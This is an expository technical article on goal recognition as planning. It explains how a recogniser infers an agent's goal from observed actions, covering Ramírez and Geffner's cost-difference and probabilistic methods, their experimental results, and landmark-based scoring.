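# Goal recognition as planning: inferring an agent's objectives from its observed actions

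## What goal recognition is and what it takes as input

Goal recognition is the task of inferring which goal an agent is pursuing from a record of its actions. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program, and so may the recogniser, which does the inferring. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s, at first largely for software that had to follow stories and conversations. Later uses include detecting intruders on a computer network, monitoring people in elder care and guessing what a program's user wants to do next. In goal recognition as planning, the recogniser has a formal model of what the agent can do. It uses planning algorithms, which normally help an agent choose its own actions, to infer the goal behind another agent's actions.

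*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) introduced the approach with a map of eleven rooms, labelled A to K. An agent starts in room A and may be heading for C, I or K. The recogniser observes it moving from A to B and, at some later point, from F to G, but observes none of the moves in between. If the agent always takes a shortest route, C is ruled out, because no shortest route from A to C contains both of those moves in that order. At least one shortest route to I and at least one to K contain them, so the answer is "I or K". This example includes most of what the method needs: a map, a starting point, a list of possible destinations, an incomplete record of movements and an assumption about how the agent picks its route.

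### Classical planning

Planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. In classical planning, the simplest form, the starting situation is completely known and every action has exactly one possible outcome.

The model describes a situation, or state, as a set of facts. In the rooms example the facts might be at(A), meaning that the agent is in room A, and door(A,B), meaning that a door leads from A to B. Any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action a has preconditions, Pre(a), which are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it. Its effects are the facts it makes true, Add(a), and the facts it makes false, Del(a). If the agent takes action a in state s, the new state is

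s′ = (s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

Each action also has a nonnegative cost. A goal is a set of facts that the agent wants to be true at the same time. A plan for that goal is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out in order from the initial state, ending in a state that contains every fact in the goal. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan is one with the lowest possible cost. A goal may have several optimal plans. If every action costs 1, which is Ramírez and Geffner's default, the optimal plans are the shortest ones.

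This way of describing actions goes back to STRIPS, a planning language that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. The standard notation today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Here is the action of walking from one room to another, adapted from a travel example in the online guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (door ?from ?to))
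  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

The names with question marks are slots that any two rooms can fill, so one definition covers every doorway on the map. With A and B in the slots, the action requires the agent to be in A and a door to lead from A to B. Afterwards the agent is in B and no longer in A, and the total cost has gone up by 1. A PDDL description has two parts, usually in separate files. The domain part holds the actions, and the problem part holds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal.

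A committee designed PDDL for a 1998 planning competition so that different planners, the programs that search for plans, could attempt the same problems. In *PDDL*, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) intended the language to express only the "physics" of a domain, and they deliberately left out advice about which actions serve which goals. For example, nothing in the definition of "move" connects it with room I or room K. This omission is essential for goal recognition because the planner has to work out the connection for each goal, so it can also handle goals that nobody had in mind when writing the model.

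The search is like finding a route through a graph whose points are states and whose links are actions. The graph for eleven rooms is small enough to draw, but a graph for n independent facts can have 2ⁿ points, so planners rely on estimates of the remaining distance to the goal to decide where to look. Even with these estimates, finding an optimal plan is generally much harder than finding a decent one.

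### The recognition problem

A planner receives a goal and looks for actions, whereas a recogniser receives actions and looks for the goal. Its full input is

- a domain model, which lists the possible facts and the actions with their preconditions, effects and costs;
- the initial state;
- a set of candidate goals;
- an observation sequence o₁, …, oₘ, in which each observation is an action from the domain model;
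- a prior probability for each candidate goal, which is how likely the recogniser takes that goal to be before it has seen the agent do anything.

The 2009 definition had everything on this list except the priors. Its solution was the set of candidate goals for which at least one optimal plan satisfies the observations. Ramírez and Geffner chose optimal plans because these are the ways a perfectly rational agent might pursue a goal. Rooms I and K both pass this test, but it doesn't show which is more likely. A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner added the priors and replaced the test with a posterior, the probability of each candidate goal given the observations, which they compute from differences in plan cost. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still uses the 2009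 problem definition.

A goal can be a combination of facts rather than a place. In *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, Pereira (2020) gives an example in which an agent stacks lettered blocks and the candidate goals are towers that spell RED, BED or SAD. Each goal specifies which block sits on which. The observer sees the agent clear block D and put it on the table, stack E on D, pick up R and stack R on E. From the full sequence, the goal is clearly RED. Pereira points out that without the final action the inference is no longer trivial, because more than one word could still be the goal. RED and BED both need E on top of D.

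A plan "satisfies" an observation sequence if it contains all the observed actions in the order in which the recogniser observed them, with any number of other actions before, between or after them. In Ramírez and Geffner's example, which uses letters for actions, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a satisfies the observations b, d, a and also a, c, a. It does not satisfy b, d, c, because the plan's only c comes before d. Formally, a strictly increasing function f must map each observation to a position in the plan where the same action occurs. For b, d, a, the function is f(1) = 2, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 6. Because f is strictly increasing, two observations cannot map to the same position in the plan.

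This definition treats an action missing from the record the same way whether a sensor missed it or the agent has yet to take it. The same test therefore works for a finished run with gaps in the log and for a run still in progress. However, the definition also never counts an action's absence from the record as evidence, which loses information when the recogniser knows it would certainly have seen that action. Ramírez and Geffner offer a simple fix, which is to delete from the domain model any such action that is not in the record, so that no plan can use it.

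A faulty sensor may report an action that the agent never took. Because the definition doesn't allow observations to be skipped, a single false one can rule out the true goal.

The entries are actions, which *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the standard assumption in classical goal recognition. When the observations are facts instead, such as that the agent was in room F at some point, Ramírez and Geffner encode each one as a dummy action that requires the fact and leaves it unchanged. Turning raw video or sensor readings into a list of actions is a separate research problem called activity recognition, and most work on goal recognition assumes it has already been solved.

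The literature often uses "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" interchangeably. The 2009 paper, for example, has "plan recognition" in its title, but its method returns a set of goals. Goal recognition returns only "I or K", while plan recognition also returns the whole plan, including how the agent got from B to F and which way it will go after G. Plan recognition is harder because a single goal can have many plans that fit the record. Even knowing the plan doesn't always determine the next action. Albrecht and Stone (2018) note in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that plans often leave the order of some steps open, in which case a plan predicts a set of possible next actions.

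### Keyhole, intended and adversarial recognition

How far a recogniser can trust the observed actions depends on the agent's attitude to the observer. In keyhole recognition, the agent acts as if nobody were watching, because it either does not know about the observer or does not care. In intended recognition, the agent wants the observer to understand and acts accordingly, as a speaker does in conversation. Cohen, Perrault and Allen introduced these two terms in 1981. In adversarial recognition, which Pereira calls obstructed recognition, the agent knows about the observer and acts to conceal its goal.

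Albrecht and Stone found that the vast majority of methods assume the keyhole case. The 2009 definition also makes this assumption, because an agent that follows an optimal plan for its goal takes no extra actions to mislead anyone. If the agent in the rooms example wants to reach C and goes through F and G only to mislead the recogniser, the recogniser rules out C entirely, even though C is the correct answer.

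### Plan libraries and what replaced them

Before 2009, most recognisers worked from a plan library, a hand-built collection of the plans people might follow in some domain. Henry Kautz and James Allen published the first general theory of this approach in 1986. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) explains it with a library of four activities. Going hiking involves going to the woods. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank, and cashing a cheque involves only going to the bank.

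Now the recogniser learns that somebody has got a gun. Nothing strictly follows from this, because the library implies that a bank robber gets a gun, and the recogniser needs the reverse inference. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so that every observed step belongs to some activity in it. This implies that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. Next the person goes to a bank. This could still be a hunting trip with a cheque to cash on the way, so Kautz also assumes that the observed steps belong to as few separate activities as possible, which makes robbery the conclusion. If the recogniser later finds out that no robbery is under way, it drops the second assumption and concludes that the person is hunting and also cashing a cheque.

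Kautz acknowledged that the theory suits domains in which a designer can list in advance every way of achieving a goal, and that it recognises only stereotyped behaviour. Kautz also considered letting the recogniser assemble new plans from the preconditions and effects of actions, but put the idea off because it could assemble infinitely many. Ramírez and Geffner took up more or less this option eighteen years later. By then planners had become good at finding efficient plans without enumerating the rest, so the recogniser could use a planner to generate the plans it needed instead of looking them up.

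The most obvious advantage of a domain model over a plan library is that it takes less work to write. Writing out plans is tedious, and the recognizer will miss an agent that reaches its goal by a plan the library omits. A domain model needs only the actions. It also works better when an agent has two goals at once. Ramírez and Geffner observe that a plan for two goals is in general more than the two separate plans combined, since steps for one goal can help or hinder the other. A library can't be used to work out the combined plan, but a planner can treat both goals as one. In 2010 they converted a plan library for network intrusion into a domain model. A hacker had nine possible actions on each machine, or 180 for twenty machines. The candidate goals included combinations of up to three attacks on three different servers, and nobody had to write a plan for each combination.

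Plan libraries still have some advantages. Pereira describes recognisers that use them as fast and accurate, and a library can include habits that no cost-minimising planner would produce. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) still counts library-based recognisers as one family of methods, alongside planning-based recognisers and "model-free" ones, which replace the domain model with something learned from data. Recognisers that work with task hierarchies are also closely related to Kautz's scheme.

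A planning-based recogniser still has to be given a lot of information. In the classical setting, it must be given the full initial state, which the agent must also know. Most methods assume that the domain model is complete and correct. The action costs deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because they encode assumptions about the agent's preferences. For example, if the model assigns a cost of 1 to every doorway, the recogniser will treat an agent's route around a noisy corridor as a detour, even if the route is sensible because the agent dislikes noise.

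Another input is the list of candidate goals. The usual formulation assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, so an agent with two aims fits only if somebody has entered the pair as a single candidate. It therefore also assumes that the list includes the true goal, which in effect applies to goals the completeness requirement that Kautz placed on plans. If the agent in the rooms example were heading to room J, which is not a candidate, the recogniser would still compare C, I and K and return "I or K". A probabilistic recogniser has the same problem, since it divides all of its probability among the listed goals.

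## Ranking goals by comparing plan costs

A planner has no input for observed actions. To use one for goal recognition, Ramírez and Geffner turned the observations into extra goals, which planners already handle.

### The equal-cost test

In the 2009 method, the recogniser adds a new fact, called a marker, to the domain model for each observation. The marker starts false, becomes true when a plan includes the observed action at the right point in the order, and never becomes false again. The rooms example has two observations, so the recogniser adds two markers, p₁ and p₂. It also adds a second version of each observed action. The new version of move(A,B) has the same preconditions and effects as the original but also makes p₁ true. The new version of move(F,G) makes p₂ true and has p₁ as an additional precondition, so a plan can achieve the markers only in the order of the observations.

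For each candidate goal G, the recogniser then solves two planning problems. The first is to find the lowest-cost plan that reaches G, whose cost is c(G). The second is to find the lowest-cost plan that reaches G and makes every marker true. Ramírez and Geffner prove that the plans that reach G and make every marker true correspond one to one to the plans for G that satisfy the observation sequence O, so the lowest cost among them is c(G, O).

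The second cost can never be lower than the first, because any plan that reaches G and the markers also reaches G. If the two costs are equal, at least one optimal plan for G satisfies the observations, and the recogniser keeps G. If the second cost is higher, an agent pursuing G would have needed a suboptimal plan to produce these observations, and the recogniser drops G.

The worked example uses a tower of six lettered blocks that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. The agent can hold one block at a time, and each action (lifting a block off another, picking one up from the table, putting one down, stacking one on another) costs 1. The agent wants to spell one of three words, reading downwards: "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it lift T off A, later lift R off E, and later still pick up T from the table.

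Ramírez and Geffner give 14 as the optimal cost of each word. An optimal plan for "year" moves T once, to get it out of the way, and has no reason to touch it again. In "yeast", T is the bottom letter, so it can stay where the agent first puts it down. Any plan for either word that includes picking up T from the table costs more than 14, and the recogniser eliminates both words. In "tray", T goes on top, so it has to wait somewhere until A and R are in place beneath it. Picking it up from the table is part of an optimal plan, the two costs are equal, and "tray" is the only word left. (The optimal cost of "tray" is actually 16, because T, A and R each have to move twice, but the test depends only on whether the two costs are equal.)

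Optimal planning is slow, so the 2009 paper also tries two approximations. One uses a modified version of FF, a fast planner that doesn't guarantee optimal plans. The modified planner includes as many of the observed actions as it can in its plan for each goal, and the recogniser keeps the goals whose plans include the most. The other approximation builds a rough plan for each goal without search, using a simplified model where actions never make any fact false, and again counts the observed actions.

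Ramírez and Geffner compared all three versions on more than 2,400 problems in four domains. In the block-words domain, the exact test left an average of 10.3 of about 20 candidate words when the recogniser was given a tenth of the plan (about one action), 2.1 when it was given half, and 1.2 when it was given the whole plan. The version without search ran thousands of times faster, and its answers overlapped with the exact ones by 74% to 94%. In a navigation domain, both approximations gave the same answers as the exact test once the recogniser had at least 30% of the actions.

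### One wasted step

If the agent in the rooms example walks from A to B and straight back to A, perhaps because it forgot something, no optimal plan for C, I or K contains both moves, since a shortest route never passes through the same room twice. The recogniser therefore eliminates all three goals, including the true one, and returns an empty set. Later observations can't restore a goal, because each one only adds a requirement.

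This is a serious weakness in a method for observing real agents. Ramírez and Geffner suggested a remedy at the end of the 2009 paper. The extra cost c(G, O) − c(G) measures how far the agent deviates from the best plans for G, so a recogniser could use it to weight the goals instead of just filtering them. The 2010 method follows this idea but subtracts a different cost.

It compares c(G, O) with c(G, ¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not satisfy the observations. This second condition is weak. A plan meets it by leaving out just one of the observed actions or by taking them in a different order, even if it contains all the rest. The cost difference is

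Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O).

Δ is positive when an agent pursuing G would need a higher-cost plan to comply with the observations than to avoid complying, and negative when the reverse is true. The lower-cost plan of the two is always optimal for G, so a goal passes the 2009 test exactly when Δ is zero or less.

The markers also become simpler. Ramírez and Geffner give each observed action one conditional effect instead of adding new versions of actions. This effect makes the action's marker true if the previous observation's marker is already true. The last marker is then true at the end of a plan only if the plan satisfies the whole sequence. To get c(G, O), the recogniser adds "the last marker is true" to the goal, and to get c(G, ¬O) it adds "the last marker is false". Both are ordinary planning problems, so an existing planner can solve them without changes to its code. The recogniser runs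 the planner twice for each candidate goal.

### From costs to probabilities

To turn cost differences into probabilities, the recogniser needs a model of how the agent chooses among plans. Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent pursuing G is more likely to follow a lower-cost plan, with the probability of following a plan π proportional to exp(−β·c(π)). This is a Boltzmann distribution, a form borrowed from physics, and the positive number β is the rationality parameter. With β = 1, each extra unit of cost makes a plan about 2.7 times less likely.

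A given plan either satisfies the observations or doesn't. The likelihood P(O|G), meaning the probability of the observations if the goal is G, is therefore the share of the total weight that belongs to plans satisfying O:

P(O|G) = (sum of exp(−β·c(π)) over plans for G that satisfy O) / (sum of exp(−β·c(π)) over all plans for G).

Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, write the likelihood in the same way for observations that form the beginning of a plan, except that their observer may know only a sample of the possible plans. The full sums are usually impractical to compute, because an agent that may take detours has an enormous number of plans for each goal, or infinitely many if it can go in circles.

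Ramírez and Geffner replace each sum with its largest term. Among the plans that satisfy O, the largest term belongs to the cheapest, so it is exp(−β·c(G, O)). Among the plans that don't, it is exp(−β·c(G, ¬O)). Every plan for G belongs to one group or the other, which gives

P(O|G) = exp(−β·c(G, O)) / [exp(−β·c(G, O)) + exp(−β·c(G, ¬O))].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(−β·c(G, O)) leaves only the cost difference:

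P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β·Δ)).

The likelihood is 1/2 when Δ is zero. It approaches 0 as Δ grows and 1 as Δ becomes more negative. The goals that passed the 2009 test are the ones with a likelihood of at least 1/2, but the others now keep some probability instead of being ruled out.

Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior P(G):

P(G|O) = P(O|G)·P(G) / (sum of P(O|G′)·P(G′) over all candidate goals G′).

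The result is the posterior. If all the priors are equal, the most probable goal is simply the one with the smallest Δ.

Ramírez and Geffner's main example is the Noisy Walk. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid and heads for one of six goals, labelled A to F. A horizontal or vertical step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. The agent reaches E, but its wandering route fits no optimal plan for any goal, so the 2009 test would return no goals.

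After step 6, the cheapest way to reach A while complying with the observed steps costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.24. The cheapest way to reach A without complying costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.07. The difference is 6 − 2√2 ≈ 3.17. For C the difference is only 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.83. With β = 1, the likelihoods are

- for A, 1 / (1 + exp(3.17)) ≈ 0.04;
- for C, 1 / (1 + exp(0.83)) ≈ 0.30.

With equal priors, C is therefore about 7.6 times as probable as A. If A's prior were ten times C's, A would still be the more probable goal.

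Up to step 3 of the walk, the posterior is highest for goals A, B and C. After step 7 it is highest for C and D, and only after step 11 is it highest for E alone. The recogniser ranks wrong goals highest for most of the walk because the early steps suit them better, not because the calculation is faulty. Unlike the 2009 test, the recogniser can recover when the evidence changes.

The choice of β has a large effect on the probabilities:

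| β | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of C | C's advantage over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 7.6 times |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 91 times |

As β approaches zero, every likelihood approaches 1/2 and the posterior approaches the prior, because behaviour assumed to be random gives no evidence about the goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, describe β as a "soft rationality" assumption. As β increases, the modelled agent goes from acting almost at random to nearly always taking the action that looks best. The right value depends on the units of cost, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β. With equal priors, β affects the goals' posterior probabilities but not their order.

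### Predicting the observations or merely permitting them

Ramírez and Geffner use another grid to defend subtracting c(G, ¬O) rather than c(G), which is easier to compute. The agent can move only horizontally or vertically, and its first move is up. Three goals lie above the agent: L to the left, M straight ahead and R to the right. The move is on a shortest route to each goal, so all three pass the 2009 test and the simpler difference c(G, O) − c(G) is zero for all of them.

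Masters and Sardina (2019) work through this example numerically in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*. The shortest routes to L and R cost 15 whether or not the agent complies with the observation, so Δ = 0. M is 10 steps straight up. To reach M without complying, the agent has to step aside and back again, which costs 12, so Δ = 10 − 12 = −2. With β = 1, the likelihood is 0.88 for M and 0.50 for L and R. With equal priors, the posterior is about 0.47 for M and about 0.27 each for L and R.

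An agent heading for M had good reason to go up, whereas one heading for L or R could just as well have gone sideways first, so M is, in Ramírez and Geffner's terms, the better predictor of the observation. According to *Planning and Plan Recognition* (Geffner, 2011), a goal predicts the observations worst when the agent has to go out of its way to comply with them, and best when it has to go out of its way to avoid doing so. If every plan for a goal satisfies the observations, Δ is −∞ and the likelihood is 1.

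The recogniser can rank a false goal above the true one even when the agent behaves perfectly. If the agent in the example is heading to R by a shortest route and happens to start by going up, the recogniser ranks M above R. This ranking is still justified, because an agent with goal M is more likely to start by going up than an agent with goal R.

A goal that permits the observations at no extra cost (Δ = 0) has a likelihood of 1/2. Since no likelihood can exceed 1, a goal that predicts the observations perfectly can be at most twice as probable as a goal with Δ = 0 and the same prior. But when the observations are a detour for a goal, there is no limit on how many times less probable it can be.

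Masters and Sardina prove that the two ways of calculating the difference give different results only when every optimal plan for a goal satisfies the observations. Otherwise, some optimal plan doesn't satisfy them, so c(G, ¬O) equals c(G). Masters and Sardina argue that the exception matters little and is probably even rarer outside navigation. Cooking pasta, for example, requires filling a saucepan and opening a packet. If the observer sees the two actions in that order, an optimal plan with the order reversed doesn't satisfy the observations. Δ is then zero, so the goal gets no credit for the two actions, even though every pasta cook has to take them.

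Masters and Sardina also question whether a goal should always rank higher because avoiding the observed actions would lengthen the journey more. Suppose a passenger boards London's Circle Line at Edgware Road and an observer sees them at Great Portland Street. They may be going to King's Cross, Moorgate or Liverpool Street, which come in that order further along the line. The 2010 formula ranks King's Cross first, because going round the other way would add the most to that journey. Masters and Sardina accept the principle but doubt that this is a sensible conclusion about the passenger. The objection has some force, but the formula gives the goals nearly equal likelihoods when the alternative routes are much longer. With β = 1, the likelihood is already 0.98 at Δ = −4, so making Δ more negative can hardly affect the posterior.

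### What the cheapest plan leaves out

Replacing each sum with its largest term ignores the number of plans. Ramírez and Geffner themselves give an example of the resulting error. Suppose a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one satisfies the observations. If these are the only plans, the probability that the agent satisfies the observations is 1/4. But the formula compares only the cheapest plan that satisfies them with the cheapest plan that doesn't. These cost the same, so Δ = 0 and the formula gives a likelihood of 1/2.

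The same thing happens on the grid. Of the 3,003 shortest routes to R, 2,002 begin with a move up. An agent choosing among them at random would move up first two-thirds of the time, but the formula again gives 1/2. Masters and Sardina alter the grid by placing an obstacle so that L has only two shortest routes, one of them through the observed position, while R still has 3,003. Observing the agent there should strongly favour L over R, but the formula gives them equal scores.

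Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and when the best plan on each side is unique or the two have different costs. The second condition often fails. Masters and Sardina report that a replication of the 2010 tests found several optimal plans for each goal in most problems. Researchers still use the approximation. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) replaces each of its sums with a single representative term and cites the 2010 paper as precedent. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also compares the costs of two optimal plans for each goal and uses a Boltzmann distribution to convert the result into a likelihood.

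One way to avoid this problem is to simulate the agent. Ramírez and Geffner (2011) do this for agents that see only part of their surroundings and whose actions have uncertain results. For each goal, they run many simulations in which the agent picks actions at random but favours those with a low expected cost. The likelihood is the fraction of runs that satisfy the observations, so all of a goal's plans that satisfy them count towards it.

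In one example, a man searches three drawers for item A, item B or both. A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2, while B has only a 0.1 chance of being in drawer 1. He may overlook an item that is there. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The prior probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for both, and the posteriors are 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. He probably missed A in drawer 1 the first time and went back to check.

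In *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (2016), Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea kept the classical setting but had the planner generate many plans instead of the two with the lowest cost. They sampled either the 1,000 lowest-cost plans or 50 plans that differ widely from one another, gave each plan a weight, and added up the weights for each goal. A plan's weight falls with each observation it fails to explain and each observable fact it would have produced that is missing from the record.

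The second penalty accounts for steps the observer would have missed, which the 2010 formula ignores. In a small grid example, the formula gives goal B a probability of 0.65 and goal A 0.35, because the observed steps fit an optimal route to B. But the observer would have missed many steps if the agent were going to B, and only two on a route to A. Sohrabi and colleagues' method therefore ranks A higher. Which answer is better depends on how reliable the sensors are, which the 2010 method does not take as input.

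### The 2010 experiments

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains. Three came from the 2009 paper: spelling words with blocks, carrying keys across a grid with locked cells, and delivering packages by truck and plane. The other three, which they derived from existing plan libraries, were attacks on computer networks, a student's movements around a campus, and making breakfast, lunch or dinner in a kitchen.

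Each problem had a true goal and a plan generated for it, and the recogniser received 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the plan's actions. The plans were optimal in the blocks, grid, packages and network attack domains and suboptimal in the campus and kitchen domains. Every action cost 1 and all goals had equal priors. Each result is an average over 15 problems.

The experiments used two planners in three configurations. HSP\*F finds optimal plans and had up to four hours per problem. LAMA is faster but doesn't guarantee optimal plans. It ran in an "anytime" mode that kept looking for better plans for up to 240 seconds, and in a greedy mode that stopped at the first plan it found.

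The table shows results for the optimal planner and greedy LAMA at two levels of observation. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal is among the goals ranked most likely, and spread is the average number of goals given that top rank. Times are in seconds for a complete recognition problem, including computing both plans for every goal.

| Domain (average number of goals) | Actions observed | Optimal: accuracy | Optimal: spread | Optimal: time | Greedy: accuracy | Greedy: spread | Greedy: time |
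|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block words (20) | 10% | 100% | 6.0 | 1,184 | 0% | 1.7 | 53 |
| | 50% | 100% | 2.2 | 1,423 | 54% | 1.2 | 53 |
| Grid with keys (7.5) | 10% | 75% | 1.4 | 73 | 75% | 1.4 | 4 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 203 | 100% | 1.0 | 9 |
| Network intrusion (15) | 10% | 100% | 1.8 | 26 | 100% | 2.2 | 4 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 104 | 100% | 1.0 | 4 |
| Package delivery (10) | 10% | 90% | 2.3 | 121 | 60% | 1.8 | 4 |
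| | 50% | 100% | 1.2 | 814 | 100% | 1.2 | 5 |
| Campus (2) | 10% | 93% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 67% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 80% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen (3) | 10% | 88% | 1.3 | 78 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.3 | 219 | 100% | 1.3 | 0.7 |

With the optimal planner, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely once the recogniser saw half the actions. But accuracy has to be read together with spread, the number of goals tied for most likely. In block words at 10%, where the recogniser saw about one action, accuracy was 100% but six words were tied, so a guess at a single word would usually have been wrong.

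The intrusion domain gave the best results. With both planners, the hacker's goal was among the most likely in every problem at every level of observation, and it was the single most likely goal when at least half the actions were observed. This is probably because each attack requires actions on a particular server, so even a couple of observed actions exclude most of the 15 goals. Greedy LAMA needed 4 to 6 seconds.

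In block words, greedy LAMA never had the true word among the most likely with 10% of the actions observed, and it reached only 73% accuracy with the whole plan. The method subtracts one plan cost from another, and a difference of one or two actions can decide the ranking, so a planner that overshoots by a few actions can reverse it. The 2009 results suggest that block words are especially prone to this. Plans from the modified FF planner averaged 12 to 13 actions there when it saw few observations, against an optimal length of 8.6, whereas in package delivery they were within half an action of the optimum. More time largely solved the problem. Anytime LAMA reached 75% accuracy with 10% of the actions observed and matched the optimal planner from 30% onwards.

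These experiments provide little evidence about whether the probabilities themselves are right. With equal priors, the order of the goals depends only on Δ, so accuracy and spread would have been the same for any value of β. A recogniser could rank the true goal first every time and still be far too confident, or not confident enough. The test conditions also favoured the recogniser, because the true goal was always on the list, the domain model was correct, and in four of the six domains the agent followed an optimal plan under the same costs the recogniser used.

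Sohrabi and colleagues later reran the method on over 1,000 problems in four of these domains, using a newer optimal planner and a mixture of optimal and suboptimal plans. In their version of the intrusion domain, which had 20 goals, the method ranked the true goal among the most likely in only 40% of problems, even when the recogniser had a complete and correct record. They suggest that the method works poorly on long observation sequences that don't all come from an optimal plan. A later section covers how the formula behaves when the agent acts erratically.

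False observations reduced accuracy much more. Sohrabi and colleagues took observation sequences averaging about 16 entries and added two that the agent had not produced. In the grid domain, accuracy with a full record fell from 81% to zero. Across all four domains, the 2010 method gave the true goal more than a 5% probability in only 35% of the noisy problems, compared with 79% for their own method with 50 diverse plans. A false observation can make c(G, O) very high or leave no complying plan at all, and the likelihood of the true goal then falls sharply.

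*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* points out another limitation of this problem set and its descendants. They don't test different observation sequences for the same goal, although an agent often has several equally good plans. The researchers generated five plans for each goal and found that a more recent recogniser became noticeably less reliable when few of the agent's actions were observed. They didn't rerun the 2010 method, but its results come from data with the same limitation.

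Running time is also an obstacle. With 20 candidate goals, the recogniser has to solve 40 planning problems, which took the optimal planner 20 to 35 minutes in the block words domain. That may be acceptable for analysing a record of finished behaviour. But Masters and Sardina note that while the agent is still acting, the recogniser has to recompute both costs for every goal after each new observation, whereas c(G) in the simpler difference stays the same throughout.

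## Faster recognisers: landmarks, linear programs and language models

Rerunning the cost-difference method after every new observation quickly becomes impractical. With 20 candidate words and a plan of 15 actions, the recogniser must solve 600 planning problems, which would take five to nine hours at the speed of the optimal planner in the block words domain. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to rank goals with less planning or none.

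### Landmarks

A landmark for a goal is a fact that must hold, or an action that must occur, at some point in every plan that achieves the goal. For example, if only one key opens a cell, holding that key is a landmark for any goal inside the cell. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) scores each goal by how many of its landmarks the agent has reached, which the recogniser can do without calling a planner.

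Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so Pereira and colleagues extract only a subset. They use an algorithm from 2004 that works backwards from the goal. If all the actions that could produce a needed fact share a precondition, that precondition may be a landmark. To check, the algorithm removes every action that produces the precondition and tests whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified model where actions never make facts false. If even this easier problem has no solution, the precondition is a landmark. The check is fast, and the recogniser extracts the landmarks only once for each goal.

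Pereira and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the RED, BED and SAD towers from the earlier example. At the start, E is on A, D is on B, and R and S are on the table with nothing on top of them. The observer sees only two of the agent's actions, lifting E off A and stacking E on D. The algorithm finds ten landmarks for RED, and the recogniser counts six of them as reached:

- R is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it (true at the start).
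- R is clear and on the table, and the agent's hand is empty (true at the start).
- D is clear and on B, and the hand is empty (true at the start).
- E is clear and on A, and the hand is empty (a precondition of lifting E).
- The agent is holding E, and D is clear (a precondition of stacking E on D).
- E is on D (an effect of stacking it there).

The other four are holding D, having D on the table, holding R while E is clear, and having R on E. The agent has already put D on the table, but neither observed action shows this. Pereira and colleagues count 5 landmarks out of 10 for BED and 5 out of 11 for SAD.

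Their completion score groups the landmarks by the part of the goal they belong to and averages the results:

completion(G) = (1/|G|) · sum over each fact g in G of (landmarks reached for g) / (all landmarks for g).

RED consists of four facts. The agent has reached 1 of 1 landmarks for "R is clear", 3 of 3 for "E is on D", 1 of 3 for "R is on E" and 1 of 3 for "D is on the table", so the score is about 0.67. SAD gets 0.58 and BED gets 0.54. A second version, the uniqueness score, gives less weight to landmarks that several goals share, because they do little to distinguish the goals. It gives RED 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42.

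RED is the correct answer, but the observed actions don't favour it over BED. Both words need E on D, so every plan for either word includes both actions, and the 2010 formula would give the two goals the same likelihood. RED scores higher because R was clear from the start, whereas B was underneath D. The scores also put SAD above BED, although stacking E on D is necessary for BED and wastes two actions for SAD. With β = 1, the 2010 formula would give BED a likelihood of 1 and SAD 0.12. Completion scores measure how much of a goal is already in place, which is related to, but different from, how well the goal explains the agent's behaviour.

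The recogniser has very little to compute, because for each new action it only checks the preconditions and effects against its lists of landmarks. The lists also record some of the order in which landmarks must be reached, which helps when observations are missing. If an agent has to pass through A, B and C in turn and the observer sees it only at C, the recogniser counts A and B as reached too.

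Pereira and colleagues tested the scores on thousands of problems in 15 domains. Recognition took about 0.7 seconds and never more than one second. Ramírez and Geffner's search-free approximation from 2009 took up to 25 seconds, and their 2010 method took up to 1,200 seconds, which was the time limit. When the recogniser returned every goal within 20 percentage points of the best score, it was more accurate than nearly all the other methods, although it sometimes returned more goals. It did worst when given 30% of the actions or fewer. In most domains its accuracy was then similar to or lower than that of the other methods, because a short record contains few landmarks.

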